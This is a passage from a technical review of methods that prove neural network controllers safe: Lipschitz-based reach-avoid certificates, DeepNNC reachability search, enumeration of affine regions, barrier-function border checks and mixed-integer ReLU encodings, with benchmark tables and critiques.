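As with a Lyapunov function, the guarantee has no time limit. Žikelić and colleagues point out that methods that replace the loop with a finite model need a larger model to cover a longer time. Their certificate cannot prove avoidance with probability exactly 1, since $\frac{1}{1-\rho}$ would then be infinite.

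### From the centre of a cell to the whole cell

The third condition has to hold at infinitely many states, and a computer can test only finitely many. Badings and colleagues therefore test a stronger inequality at the centre $\tilde x$ of each cell:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(f(\tilde x, u(\tilde x), \omega))\big] < V_{LB}(\tilde x) - \tau K, \qquad K = L_V L_f (L_\pi + 1).$$

Here $V_{LB}$ is a lower bound on $V$ over the cell, and $\tau$ is the greatest distance from the cell's centre to any point in it. $L_V$, $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ are Lipschitz bounds for the certificate, the plant and the controller. The bounds for the two networks come from the weighted norms and averaged activations described above.

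To see why this is enough, take any other state $x$ in the cell.

1. It differs from the centre by at most $\tau$, so the controller's command differs by at most $L_\pi\tau$.
2. State and command together therefore differ by at most $(L_\pi + 1)\tau$.
3. For any given value of the noise, the plant multiplies this difference by at most $L_f$, and the certificate multiplies it by at most $L_V$.

So the expected next value of $V$ from $x$ is at most $\tau K$ higher than from the centre. By the test, this value is below $V_{LB}$ and hence below $V(x)$. There are finitely many cells and each passes the test by a positive margin, so the smallest margin can serve as the fixed drop $\epsilon$. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) derives the same factor, $L_f(1+L_\pi)$, for groups of interacting systems, using the 2-norm.

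Each cell is a box of half-width $\tau/d$. The Lipschitz bounds are in the 1-norm, in which the corner of a box with half-width $h$ is a distance $dh$ from the centre, so keeping the corner within $\tau$ of the centre requires $h = \tau/d$. For the same constant $K$ and the same margin, a cell is $\tau$ wide with two state variables and $\tau/2$ wide with four, so adding dimensions makes the cells smaller as well as more numerous.

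Each test also involves an average over the noise, which has no simple formula when $V$ is a neural network. Badings and colleagues divide the noise range into cells too, take an upper bound on $V$ for each cell, and weight each bound by the probability that the noise falls in that cell. Most of their benchmarks with two state variables use 144 noise cells, so each state cell requires 144 evaluations. One benchmark with stronger noise uses 576.

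They use interval bound propagation for $V_{LB}$ and the first two conditions. This method passes an interval of inputs through the network layer by layer and usually gives tighter bounds than a Lipschitz constant. Applying it to the third condition would require piecewise linear bounds on the plant, and they did not try this.

### The cost of a high probability

The margin $\tau K$ grows with $L_V$, and the certificate's own conditions force $L_V$ up. $V$ has to rise from at most 1 at the starting states to at least $\frac{1}{1-\rho}$ at the unsafe ones, so

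$$L_V \ge \frac{1}{\mathrm{dist}}\left(\frac{1}{1-\rho} - 1\right),$$

where dist is the shortest distance between the two sets. At $\rho = 0.9999$ the numerator is 9,999. At 99.9999% it is 999,999. No method of bounding Lipschitz constants can avoid this, because it applies to the true constant of any valid certificate.

Badings and colleagues' solution is to train the network to represent the logarithm of the certificate. The new function has to be at most 0 at the starting states and at least $\log\frac{1}{1-\rho}$ at the unsafe ones. The lower limit on its Lipschitz constant falls to

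$$L_V \ge \frac{1}{\mathrm{dist}}\,\log\frac{1}{1-\rho},$$

with a numerator of 9.2 at 99.99% and 13.8 at 99.9999%. In their harder version of the linear system, the unsafe set lies between the start and the target, only 0.4 from the start. At 99.99%, an ordinary certificate there needs a Lipschitz constant of at least 25,000, while a logarithmic one could have a constant as low as 23.

The third condition changes too. The logarithmic version is

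$$\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{V(\text{next state})}\big] \le V(x) - \epsilon,$$

which is harder to satisfy than an expected decrease in $V$ itself, because the exponential gives extra weight to unlucky noise. In practice the lower threshold matters more.

The logarithm also allows a better test at the cell centre. Moving from the centre to another state in the cell adds at most $\tau K$ to $V$, which multiplies $e^V$ by at most $e^{\tau K}$. The safety margin is therefore proportional to the certificate's value. A test on $e^V$ has to subtract the same amount everywhere, large enough for the steepest part of the function near the unsafe set, even where $e^V$ is small and nearly flat.

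In an example from the paper, $\rho = 0.9999$, $\tau = 0.001$, $K = 20$, and the logarithmic certificate is at least 5 throughout a cell, so $e^V$ is at least 148.4. With the percentage margin, the expected next value of $e^V$ has to be below 145.5. With the fixed margin it would have to be below −51.6, which is impossible because $e^V$ is never negative. Raising the fixed-margin limit to 145.5 would require reducing $\tau$ to about 0.000015. The logarithmic test therefore permits cells more than 60 times as wide in each dimension, which means at least 3,600 times fewer cells with two state variables and nearly 13 million times fewer with four. (The paper prints 20 as the constant for $e^V$, but its results are consistent only if 20 is $K$.) The example compares two tests of the same certificate, so it does not measure how well an ordinary certificate could do if trained from the start.

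### Splitting only the cells that need it

Even with the logarithm, the margin is too large for a coarse grid. For the inverted pendulum at 99.9999%, Badings and colleagues report average Lipschitz bounds of 120 for the certificate and 0.47 for the controller. These give a $K$ of about 690, slightly smaller than the formula above would give, because their program bounds the plant's response to the state and to the command separately. Their initial $\tau$ of 0.01 gives a margin of 6.9, which is half the total increase required of the certificate. If $V$ falls by 0.1 per step, $\tau$ has to be below 0.00015, and a uniform grid that fine would have around 90 million cells.

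A tighter Lipschitz bound would make little difference here. LipBaB, the branch-and-bound method, puts the certificate's true Lipschitz constant at 67 or more on average, so even using the exact value would reduce $L_V$ by at most about 44%.

The program saves work by refining the grid only where cells fail their test, since cells that pass need no further checks. If the centre of a failed cell violates the original condition, the certificate is wrong and smaller cells cannot help. The program then stops refining and returns the failed points as counterexamples, which a training procedure uses to correct the certificate. Otherwise, the margin may be too large, and the program splits the cell. It estimates how much smaller the cell has to be by dividing the gap between $V$ and its expected next value by $K$.

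A single split can divide the cell width by up to 10 with two state variables, 4 with three and 2 with four, producing up to 100, 64 and 16 new cells respectively. A typical run goes through 3 to 10 rounds of training and checking, and each check takes about 20 seconds on a computer with one high-end graphics card.

### Results with two to four state variables

The table compares ordinary and logarithmic certificates, both with the tighter Lipschitz bounds. The highest probability that Badings and colleagues tried was 99.9999%. They ran each case with ten random seeds and counted it as a failure if three or more runs did not finish. The time limit was 30 minutes, except for the drone.

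| Benchmark | State variables | Highest probability, ordinary certificate | Highest probability, logarithmic certificate | Average time for the latter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2 | 99.99% | 99.9999% | 42 s |
| Linear system, harder version | 2 | none | 99.9999% | 175 s |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 90% | 99.9999% | 137 s |
| Collision avoidance | 2 | 99% | 99.9999% | 137 s |
| Triple integrator | 3 | 90% | 99.9999% | 454 s |
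| Planar robot | 3 | none | 99.99% | 400 s |
| Drone | 4 | not reported | 99.99%, in 5 of 10 runs | up to 90 min |

The logarithm extends what the method can prove. Run times rise steeply with the number of state variables, from one to three minutes with two variables to about seven with three. With four, half the runs failed despite a longer time limit and a smaller network. The systems and settings differ, so these times do not give a growth rate, but Badings and colleagues themselves say that cell-based methods do not scale with the state dimension.

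The times are for a training procedure that adjusts the controller along with the certificate, so the resulting proof is about the modified controller, not the original. The original controllers were also easy cases, because their training penalised large Lipschitz constants. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) uses a similar penalty, which applies whenever the norm product exceeds a chosen threshold.

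Badings and colleagues therefore repeated the tests at 99.9999% on controllers from four standard reinforcement learning algorithms, without any such penalty. Most cases with two state variables still succeeded, typically in one to twelve minutes. But no single set of training settings worked for every benchmark. The settings that worked for all the pendulum controllers failed on some of the other controllers, mainly those trained the longest.

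### DeepNNC: searching over starting states

A verifier can also bound the closed loop's state at a given time directly, without a certificate. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (Zhang, Ruan and Xu, 2023) does this with a tool called DeepNNC. The plant runs in continuous time, $\dot x = f(x, u)$, and the controller updates its command at fixed intervals. For a chosen time $t$, the tool treats the state at $t$ as a function $\phi$ of the starting state and searches for $\phi$'s smallest and largest values. If the resulting range avoids the unsafe set, the loop is safe at that time.

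The search requires $\phi$ to have a Lipschitz constant. Zhang and colleagues prove that it does by following two starting states $x_0$ and $y_0$ through one control interval. The command stays fixed during the interval, so the difference between the two commands is at most $L_n\|x_0-y_0\|$, where $L_n$ is the network's constant. The gap between the states can also feed its own growth. An inequality due to Grönwall, which limits how fast a quantity can grow when its growth rate depends on its size, then gives

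$$\|\phi(x_0,t)-\phi(y_0,t)\| \le \big(L_u L_n (t-t_0) + 1\big)\,e^{L_x(t-t_0)}\,\|x_0-y_0\|,$$

where $L_x$ and $L_u$ bound the plant's response to the state and to the command. Repeating the argument for each interval multiplies the factors together.

This bound grows very quickly. With $L_x = L_u = 1$, $L_n = 5$ and an interval of 0.1 seconds, the factor is 1.66 per interval and about 25,000 after two seconds. It has the same weakness as the simple gain condition, because it grows just as fast even when the controller is pulling all the trajectories together.

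The search itself is easiest to follow with one starting variable. Suppose the tool has simulated the loop from two neighbouring starting points $a_i$ and $a_{i+1}$, with outcomes $\phi_i$ and $\phi_{i+1}$. If the slope never exceeds $l$, the outcome between them cannot fall below

$$R_i = \frac{\phi_i + \phi_{i+1}}{2} - l\,\frac{a_{i+1} - a_i}{2}.$$

The tool finds the interval with the lowest $R_i$, runs a new simulation from the point where that value could occur, and splits the interval there. For example, suppose the outcome is 1 at both ends of an interval of length 1, with $l = 2$. The lower limit is then 0, at the midpoint. If a simulation from the midpoint gives 0.8, the lower limit for each half rises to 0.4. The search ends when the lowest outcome found is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest limit.

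For several variables, Zhang and colleagues nest the searches. The outer search varies the first variable, and for each value it tries, an inner search finds the worst case over the remaining variables. If each level tries 10 values, two variables take 100 simulations and six take a million. They say the tool's efficiency depends mainly on the input dimension and the estimate of the Lipschitz constant. They suggest replacing the nested searches with a single search along a curve that fills the box, but leave this to future work.

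### DeepNNC's speed and its soundness

Zhang and colleagues compared DeepNNC with ReachNN\*, Sherlock and Verisig 2.0, three tools that follow a set of states through time using polynomial approximations with error bounds. On six benchmarks, DeepNNC took 0.4 to 3.7 seconds per case, while the others took 3 seconds to 3.7 hours. They report average speed-ups of 768 times over ReachNN\*, 37 times over Sherlock and 56 times over Verisig 2.0. One very slow run accounts for most of the ReachNN\* average, and the median speed-up over the cases that both tools finished is about 120 times. They do not break the times down by state dimension, but they note that DeepNNC does best on low-dimensional problems.

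DeepNNC also returned the smallest sets in every comparison, partly because it searches from the starting states for each time point, so it does not carry over errors from earlier steps. Its sets still had 1.8 to 26 times the area of the region covered by 1,000 simulated trajectories.

The largest test was an aircraft with 12 state variables. Six started at zero and the other six varied, so the search had six dimensions. The benchmark lets each of the six start anywhere from 0 to 1, but Zhang and colleagues used only values from 0.9 to 1, a millionth of the volume, and found that the aircraft left its safe range. This is a correct use of the tool, but it is weak evidence that the method scales to six dimensions, because a single simulation could show the same violation, while a safety proof must cover the full range of starting values.

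A more serious objection to DeepNNC's proofs of safety is that they rely on an estimated Lipschitz constant that may be too small. Instead of the Grönwall bound, the search uses the steepest slope between neighbouring simulated points, multiplied by a factor $r > 1$. (A local variant gives more weight to the slopes near each interval.) As the sampled points fill the range, the steepest sampled slope approaches the true constant, and the factor $r$ then puts the estimate above it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the tool is sound whenever it is stopped, but their proof for a search stopped early assumes that the estimate is already large enough, which a finite number of samples cannot guarantee.

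It can fail, for example, when the outcome is 1 at one end of an interval of length 1 and 1.1 at the other, with a narrow dip to 0 in between. The sampled slope is 0.1, so with $r = 2$ the tool uses 0.2 and calculates that the outcome cannot fall below 0.95. If the tolerance is 0.05, the search stops and misses the dip. A ReLU network with four hidden units can compute this function, and a larger $r$ helps only if the search then happens to sample the dip. So a finite run is sound only if $r$ is large enough for the system being verified.

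Using a guaranteed constant would remove the objection but could make the search very slow. With the constant of 25,000 from the example above and a tolerance of 0.01, a nearly flat function of one variable would need more than a million simulations. *ReachLipBnB* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2022) keeps the guarantee by computing the network's Lipschitz bounds in advance with a convex program. It bounds the slope separately in each direction of interest, which gives tighter results than one bound for all directions, and splits the input set until the answer is accurate enough. It uses sample trajectories only to choose the directions, and a poor choice makes the computed set larger without making it wrong.

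### Which plants and networks qualify

The best argument for all these methods is that they require little of the system. Listing affine regions doesn't work for a network of smooth units such as tanh or sigmoid, because it has none. The Lipschitz bounds of Badings and colleagues hold for those units as well as for ReLUs. DeepNNC needs only the ability to simulate the loop, so it also accepted networks that mix ReLU and tanh units, whereas Sherlock handles only ReLUs and Verisig 2.0 handles only sigmoid and tanh.

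The plant can be nonlinear and noisy too. The pendulum's equations contain a sine and a limit on its speed, and the planar robot's contain products of speeds and trigonometric functions. Both systems have random disturbances. Žikelić and colleagues describe their method as the first to give reach-avoid guarantees with a chosen probability and no time limit for general Lipschitz continuous systems. They say earlier methods required a time limit, polynomial equations or a system without noise.

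However, the plant must have a Lipschitz constant small enough to give a useful bound. In the pendulum benchmark, a change in the command can change the next state by up to 8.4 times as much, and this factor enters $K$ directly. A plant whose state can jump, such as a walking robot whose foot strikes the ground, may have no Lipschitz constant.

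## How affine regions are enumerated and checked

Affine regions are worth listing because each one is easy to check. Within a region the controller is $u(x) = Cx + c$, with a known matrix $C$ and vector $c$, and linear inequalities describe the region. The strongest command the controller gives anywhere in the region is the solution to a linear program, which maximises a weighted sum subject to linear inequalities. Solvers do this quickly and find the true maximum. If the plant is affine too, the loop's equilibrium in the region solves a set of linear equations, and the eigenvalues of a matrix show whether it is stable. These calculations need no safety margin for states between test points, so a pass holds for the whole region and a failure comes with a state that violates the property.

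Enumeration gives an exact answer only if the whole loop, including the plant, is piecewise affine. If the plant's equations contain a sine, for example, one must either solve a nonlinear problem in every region or replace the plant with a ReLU network trained to imitate it, in which case the proof applies to the approximation rather than the original plant. The number of regions is also a difficulty.

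### Reachable Polyhedral Marching

Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM), the method of Vincent and Schwager, starts in one region and spreads to its neighbours until it has covered the whole range of inputs:

1. Evaluate the network at a starting point and record the activation pattern.
2. Write down one linear inequality per hidden unit, requiring the unit's weighted sum to keep its sign.
3. Remove the inequalities that add nothing. After dropping duplicates, test each remaining inequality $a^\top x \le b$ by maximising $a^\top x$ subject to all the others. If the maximum is at most $b$, the others already imply the inequality. Those that survive are the region's faces.
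4. For each face, flip the units that switch there, which gives the activation pattern of the region on the other side.
5. Add every new pattern to a queue and repeat from step 2. Stop when the queue is empty.

In a network with one input and three hidden units, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)$, enumeration can start at $x = 3$, where the activation pattern is (1, 0, 1). The first two units both give the inequality $x \ge 0$, which makes the third unit's inequality, $x \ge -1$, redundant, so the region has one face, at $x = 0$. The first two units switch there, and flipping both gives (0, 1, 1), the region from −1 to 0. Its other face, at $x = -1$, leads to (0, 1, 0). That region has no other face, so the enumeration ends with three regions out of eight conceivable patterns.

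Step 4 is harder in a network with several layers, because a unit that switches can make units in later layers switch too. Suppose a first-layer unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and is the only input to a second-layer unit. Both units are active for positive $x$ and turn off at zero, so flipping only the first would give a pattern that no input produces. Vincent and Schwager prove that a unit keeps its state unless its own inequality coincides with the face or is trivial because its weighted sum is constant in the region. For the units that may change, the program picks the state that puts the neighbouring region on the far side of the face. Since a chain of shared faces connects any two regions, the march finds them all.

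In the worst case, step 3 solves one linear program per hidden unit in every region. A quick test that encloses the region in a box can first remove up to 90% of the redundant inequalities. The method is exact in exact arithmetic, but the code checks numerically whether two inequalities are the same, so rounding can cause errors, as it can in LipMIP.

### Layer-by-layer methods

Earlier exact methods process the network one layer at a time. They cut the whole input set wherever a unit in the first layer switches, transform the pieces, and pass them to the second layer, which cuts them further. Methods based on star sets and face lattices, two ways of representing polyhedra, work like this.

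The final pieces are the same affine regions, but none is complete until the last layer, so running out of memory there leaves no usable result. RPM finishes one region at a time, so it can stop at the first unsafe one, and an interrupted run still leaves a correct partial list. It also needs less working memory, because it only has to keep each visited region's activation pattern in memory to avoid visiting that region again (300 bits for 300 units), and it can move the inequalities and matrices to disk. RPM is no faster when the property is true, because it then has to visit every region too.

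### Images, preimages and regions of attraction

The image of a set is everything the network can output for inputs in that set. For one region $\{x : Ax \le b\}$ on which the output is $y = Cx + c$, with $C$ invertible, the image is the polyhedron

$$\{y : AC^{-1}y \le b + AC^{-1}c\},$$

and the image of the whole input set is the union of such polyhedra. If $C$ is not invertible, the program has to project the polyhedron onto fewer dimensions, which takes a more general algorithm.

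The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of all inputs that produce them. Preimages are simpler to compute than forward images because they never require an inverse. If the output set is $\{y : Gy \le h\}$, the inputs in the region that lead to it satisfy $GCx \le h - Gc$ together with the region's own inequalities. To check a safety property, the verifier computes the preimage of the unsafe outputs. The property holds exactly when this preimage contains no permitted input.

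Repeatedly computing preimages yields a region of attraction. In the toy loop from the beginning of the report, the next state is $0.25x$ for positive $x$ and $0.75x$ for negative $x$. The preimage of the interval from −3 to 3 is the interval from −4 to 12, since $0.25 \times 12 = 3$ and $0.75 \times (-4) = -3$. If every state in the first interval converges to zero, so does every state in the second. Computing one more preimage extends the region to the interval from about −5.3 to 48.

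Vincent and Schwager find a starting interval or polyhedron to grow by solving $x = Cx + c$ in each region. A solution inside the region is an equilibrium, and it is stable if all eigenvalues of $C$ have magnitude below 1. Standard methods for linear systems then give a small polyhedron around the stable equilibrium that the loop cannot leave, and the program shrinks this polyhedron until it fits inside the region. Each further step back gives a larger set that is also a valid region of attraction, so one can stop after any step. The procedure considers only equilibria in the interior of a region, so it would miss the one in the toy loop, which lies on the boundary between the two regions.

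Vincent and Schwager also found a shortcut for loops that are homeomorphisms, meaning that each state has exactly one predecessor and the map is continuous in both directions. The preimage of a connected set is then connected, so the march can begin inside the preimage and ignore any region that does not border a part already found. This made one computation on a learned oscillator 16 times faster. A sufficient test for a homeomorphism is that, for every $r$, the determinant of the top-left $r \times r$ block of $C$ is non-zero and has the same sign in all regions. The toy loop passes, with slopes of 0.25 and 0.75. The function $|x|$ fails, and the preimage of the interval from 1 to 2 under it has two separate parts. The test requires the complete list of regions for a single step, but it is worthwhile when the computation covers many steps.

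### The pendulum and the collision-avoidance networks

The pendulum example concerns what any controller could achieve, rather than what a given controller does. Vincent and Schwager trained a ReLU network to imitate a pendulum with a motor at its pivot. Its three inputs are the angle, the angular speed and the motor's torque. The motor can exert at most 5 N·m, while gravity exerts up to 9.81 N·m, so the motor can hold the pendulum still only within about 31° of upright or of hanging straight down. The aim is to find the states from which some choice of torques can keep the pendulum within its permitted range forever, without passing through the bottom.

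RPM found 217 affine regions, which Vincent and Schwager then passed to MPT3, a Matlab toolbox for piecewise affine systems. MPT3 starts with all permitted states and repeatedly discards those from which no torque leads to a state still in the set. The set stopped shrinking after 61 rounds, which took 10 hours on a desktop with two server processors and 64 GB of memory. The final set was a union of 958 polyhedra in three separate parts. In the middle part, the motor can stop the pendulum from falling all the way. In the two outer parts, the pendulum hangs to one side, and the motor can keep it there but cannot lift it back up.

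The list of regions was short, so the computation took 10 hours because of repeated operations on unions of polyhedra. It also can't prove anything until the set stops shrinking. If MPT3 had run out of time after 60 rounds, the remaining set might still have contained states that could not be kept inside it.

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, serves as a benchmark for verifying the network alone. It consists of 45 networks, each with five inputs (distance, angles and speeds), 300 hidden units and five possible advisories. Under Property 3, a network must never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Vincent and Schwager checked this property for four networks on a single core of a 2013 laptop. The table compares RPM with a face-lattice method and two verifiers that search the activation patterns, Reluplex and Marabou.

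| Network | Property 3 | RPM | Face lattices | Reluplex | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,7 | false | 0.01 s | 6.66 s | 2.15 s | 0.70 s |
| 1,8 | false | 0.01 s | 5.45 s | 4.32 s | 1.49 s |
| 3,8 | true | 19.7 s | 9.35 s | 231 s | 40.1 s |
| 5,6 | true | 31.9 s | 17.3 s | 366 s | 54.1 s |

RPM benefited from stopping early on the two unsafe networks, but it found an unsafe input in 0.01 seconds, so testing a few random inputs might have worked just as well. On the two safe networks, which require a proof, the face-lattice method was about twice as fast as RPM. RPM was faster than both search tools, but Reluplex dates from 2017 and Marabou from 2019, so the comparison is weak evidence about current search tools.

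### The taxiing aircraft

Vincent and Schwager's largest example is the camera-guided aircraft with three equilibria, described at the start of this report. Its state is its distance from the runway's centreline (up to 5 metres either way) and its heading error (up to 15° either way). The aircraft moves at 5 metres per second, and the controller sets the rudder from the camera image.

In place of the camera, the loop has a surrogate of the kind described earlier, here a ReLU network that turns the two state variables into an image. Another ReLU network imitates the aircraft's motion over a fifth of a second. Connected end to end with the controller, they form one ReLU network,

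$$x(t+1) = f_{\text{dyn}}\big(x(t),\, f_{\text{ctrl}}(f_{\text{obs}}(x(t)))\big),$$

with two inputs and two outputs. As the state varies, the images trace out a two-dimensional surface in the 128-dimensional space of pixel values. Only the controller's behaviour on that surface affects the result, so the march takes place in two dimensions.

Even so, RPM took 44 hours on the desktop to list the loop's 93,298 regions, or about 1.7 seconds per region. The loop is a homeomorphism, although it was not trained to be one. Vincent and Schwager then computed preimages one step at a time for 51 steps, merging polyhedra after each step to limit their number. This gave a region of attraction for each of the two stable equilibria, with 13,805 polyhedra in all. They estimate that a standard way of finding a Lyapunov function for a piecewise affine system would have required a linear program with about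 400,000 variables.

As with any surrogate, the proof applies only to the learned loop, and Vincent and Schwager do not bound the error of the camera model or the motion model. The camera model produces exactly one image per state, and each extra variable for light or weather would add a dimension to the march.

### Listing only the regions on the border

Enumeration may be impractical because there are too many regions. Vincent and Schwager say that a network with a few hundred hidden units can have between 100,000 and a million regions in a given input set, and that no known method predicts the number accurately without listing them. At the speed of the taxiing example, a million regions would take about 20 days.

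Many affine regions don't need to be checked. If the state changes continuously, it can leave a set only by crossing the border. By Nagumo's theorem, the state never leaves a closed set if, at every point on the border, the direction of motion points inwards or along the border. A program that proves safety this way can ignore every region that lies entirely inside the set.

Jouret, Saoud and Olaru (2023), in *Safety verification of Neural-Network-based controllers*, built a verifier on this idea for linear plants $\dot x = Ax + Bu$. The set is a polyhedron, possibly with polyhedral obstacles cut out of it. Where a face of the set crosses affine region $j$, the loop obeys $\dot x = A_jx + b_j$. If $n$ is the direction pointing straight out through the face, the condition is

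$$n^\top(A_jx + b_j) \le 0.$$

The left-hand side is affine in $x$, so on each piece of the face it is largest at a corner. Checking the finitely many corners therefore gives an exact answer. If the check fails, some trajectory leaves this set, though the controller may still be safe on a smaller one.

The program cuts the set layer by layer. After each layer it discards any piece that does not touch the border, so it never computes the smaller pieces within it. Jouret and colleagues measured the run time on a 2016 laptop. They varied the network's width and depth using a mobile robot with two state variables that steers around obstacles, and varied the dimension using a chain of wagons joined by springs and dampers, with two state variables per wagon.

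| What varies | State variables | Hidden layers × units | Regions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 2 | 2 × 16 | 125 | 28 s |
| | 2 | 2 × 32 | 248 | 92 s |
| | 2 | 2 × 64 | 477 | 307 s |
| | 2 | 2 × 128 | 973 | 1,263 s |
| | 2 | 2 × 256 | 1,835 | 4,541 s |
| Depth | 2 | 1 × 32 | 122 | 31 s |
| | 2 | 4 × 32 | 412 | 263 s |
| | 2 | 6 × 32 | 597 | 566 s |
| | 2 | 8 × 32 | 862 | 1,185 s |
| Dimension | 2 | 2 × 8 | 37 | 6 s |
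| | 4 | 2 × 8 | 253 | 62 s |
| | 6 | 2 × 8 | 1,937 | 384 s |
| | 8 | 2 × 8 | 8,120 | 1,629 s |

With two state variables, doubling the width roughly doubled the number of regions and multiplied the time by three to four. Input dimension had a much stronger effect. A network with 16 hidden units and eight inputs produced over four times as many regions as one with 512 hidden units and two inputs. Jouret and colleagues consider handling eight dimensions in a reasonable time a success. It is one for an exact method on a laptop, but a controller with 16 hidden units is very small.

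The border argument also depends on continuous time. In a discrete-time loop like the taxiing aircraft's, a state well inside the set can jump over the border in one step, so the interior regions must be checked too. A digital controller updates its command at intervals, so a continuous-time proof applies to it only if the delay between updates is negligible.

### Regions on the zero level of a barrier function

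A barrier function's border is its zero level, where the function changes sign. If the barrier function is a ReLU network, one can list its affine regions instead of the controller's. This helps because the designer trains the barrier function for the proof and can choose one with few regions on the border.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *SEEV*, exploit this freedom. (Their Zhang is not the one who developed DeepNNC.) Their training procedure takes the sample states where the barrier function is close to zero, sorts them into clusters, and penalises differences in activation pattern within each cluster. The verifier then works as follows:

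1. Draw a line from a safe state to an unsafe one. The barrier function must be zero somewhere on it, and the region at that point is the first on the list.
2. Flip each unit in turn and use linear programs to test whether the resulting region exists and meets the zero level. Continue from each new region until there are no more.
3. List the places where several of these regions meet on the zero level, which the paper calls hinges.
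4. Check that, at every point of the zero level, some permitted command keeps the state from crossing it. Quick sufficient conditions come first, and a slower nonlinear solver handles whatever they leave open.

The property in step 4 supports a safety filter, a program that runs alongside the controller and replaces an unsafe command with the nearest safe one. The property is about available commands, so verifying it does not prove that a particular neural network controller is safe.

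On a spacecraft rendezvous problem with six state variables, the strongest penalty reduced the number of border regions of a 4 × 8 network from 6,371 to 627 without changing the size of the safe set. (The paper's text gives 6,218 instead of 6,371, but its table lists 6,218 for the weakest penalty.) On an obstacle-avoidance problem, the strongest penalty reduced the number of regions from 40 to 13, but the safe set shrank by 6%. With two layers of 16 units on the spacecraft problem, verification timed out unless training used the penalty, and the strongest penalty still left 13,930 regions.

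Zhang and colleagues used a desktop with one graphics card to compare SEEV with an exact method from a 2023 paper that two of them co-wrote.

| System | State variables | Hidden layers × units | Border regions | SEEV | 2023 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux (a polynomial system) | 2 | 2 × 512 | 15 | 3.3 s | 631 s |
| Obstacle avoidance | 3 | 1 × 128 | 5,778 | 20.6 s | 207 s |
| Spacecraft rendezvous | 6 | 4 × 8 | 4,918 | 60.1 s | 299 s |
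| An eight-dimensional test system | 8 | 4 × 16 | 3,984 | 22.4 s | over 3 h |

The eight-dimensional system took less time than the six-dimensional one because it had fewer border regions and because the quick conditions settled all its hinges. The network in the first row had 1,024 hidden units but only 15 regions on its zero level. Within this range, the number of border regions and the difficulty of each check predict run time better than the number of state variables does. However, the networks for six and eight dimensions had at most 64 hidden units.

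Hinges are potentially the most expensive part. If 10 regions meet at a point, there are 1,023 combinations of them to consider. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, prove that, for a loop with a fixed controller, a verifier can skip them. It is enough to check each region separately, and only those regions where the zero level forms a full face or cuts through the interior. Write $w$ for the barrier function's slope in such a region and $\dot x = f(x)$ for the loop. The set where the barrier function is non-negative is then safe from escape if and only if

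$$w^\top f(x) \ge 0$$

at every point of the zero level in every such region, edges included. Separate checks suffice because $f$ is continuous. If the motion at a corner violates the condition for one of the adjoining faces, it also does so a little way along that face, and the state escapes there.

Since the condition is exact, a violation disproves the certificate. Ren and colleagues say that no earlier method could do this for ReLU barrier functions. SEEV does return counterexamples, but they argue that encoding its condition for an optimiser makes the condition only sufficient, so a counterexample may be spurious. Whether their own checks are conclusive depends on the plant. For a linear plant, each check is a linear program. For a polynomial plant, a solver can in principle settle every case. For other plants, the solver works to a numerical tolerance and may end without a verdict.

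The new method settled all 24 certificates tested, which had two to six dimensions. The 2023 method ran out of memory on six of them. Where both finished, the new method was up to 30 times faster, except in one two-dimensional case, where it was slightly slower. The tests did not include SEEV, so it is not clear whether SEEV or the new method is faster.

Run times still rose steeply with the size of the network, and more steeply in higher dimensions. With one hidden layer, going from 32 to 96 units multiplied the run time by 24 in two dimensions and by 89 in three. In four dimensions, going from 16 to 48 units multiplied it by about 1,000. In six dimensions, with two hidden layers, going from 10 to 12 units per layer multiplied it by 16.

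Both SEEV and the method of Ren and colleagues follow the border from region to region, so one run covers only one connected piece of it. The pendulum's set has three separate parts, so they would need a starting point on the border of each. Both methods also need a piecewise linear barrier function. For networks with smooth units, *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) instead divides the state space into small simplices and computes linear bounds on each.

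## Searching the regions without listing them all

A Lipschitz bound covers every affine region with one number, while enumeration visits the regions one at a time. A search takes a middle course by bounding groups of regions. When one bound settles the question for a whole group, the program discards the group without finding or counting the regions in it. The two main ways to compute these bounds are solving linear programs inside a mixed-integer solver and bound propagation, which replaces each linear program with a quick formula.

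### One ReLU unit as four inequalities

Take a hidden unit with weighted sum $z$ and output $v = \max(0, z)$, and suppose that $z$ stays between a negative number $\ell$ and a positive number $m$ over the whole range of inputs. With a variable $\beta$ that can only be 0 or 1, the unit becomes

$$v \ge 0, \qquad v \ge z, \qquad v \le z - \ell(1-\beta), \qquad v \le m\beta.$$

If $\beta = 1$, the second and third inequalities force $v = z$, so the unit is active. If $\beta = 0$, the first and fourth force $v = 0$. A unit whose weighted sum cannot change sign needs no $\beta$. The inequalities for all the units and the input range together describe the network exactly. Maximising the output subject to them is a mixed-integer program.

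The solver first lets every $\beta$ take any value from 0 to 1, which turns the problem into a linear program. Eliminating $\beta$ then leaves one upper limit on the unit's output,

$$v \le \frac{m(z-\ell)}{m-\ell}.$$

This is the straight line, or chord, that joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The pair $(z, v)$ can now lie anywhere in the triangle between the chord and the graph. Since the triangle contains all the true values, the linear program's maximum is a sound upper bound. If the bound is too high, the solver picks a unit and treats $\beta = 0$ and $\beta = 1$ as separate branches. It drops a branch if the bound there proves the property, or if the inequalities have no solution, so no input belongs to the branch.

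A two-unit network shows how this saves work. The function

$$u(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$$

clamps $x$ between 0 and 1. For $x$ from −1 to 3 it has three regions, with patterns (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and its maximum is 1. The first linear program gives 1.5, at $x = 1$, where the first unit's chord has height 1.5 and the second unit outputs 0. That already proves that $u$ never exceeds 2, without any split.

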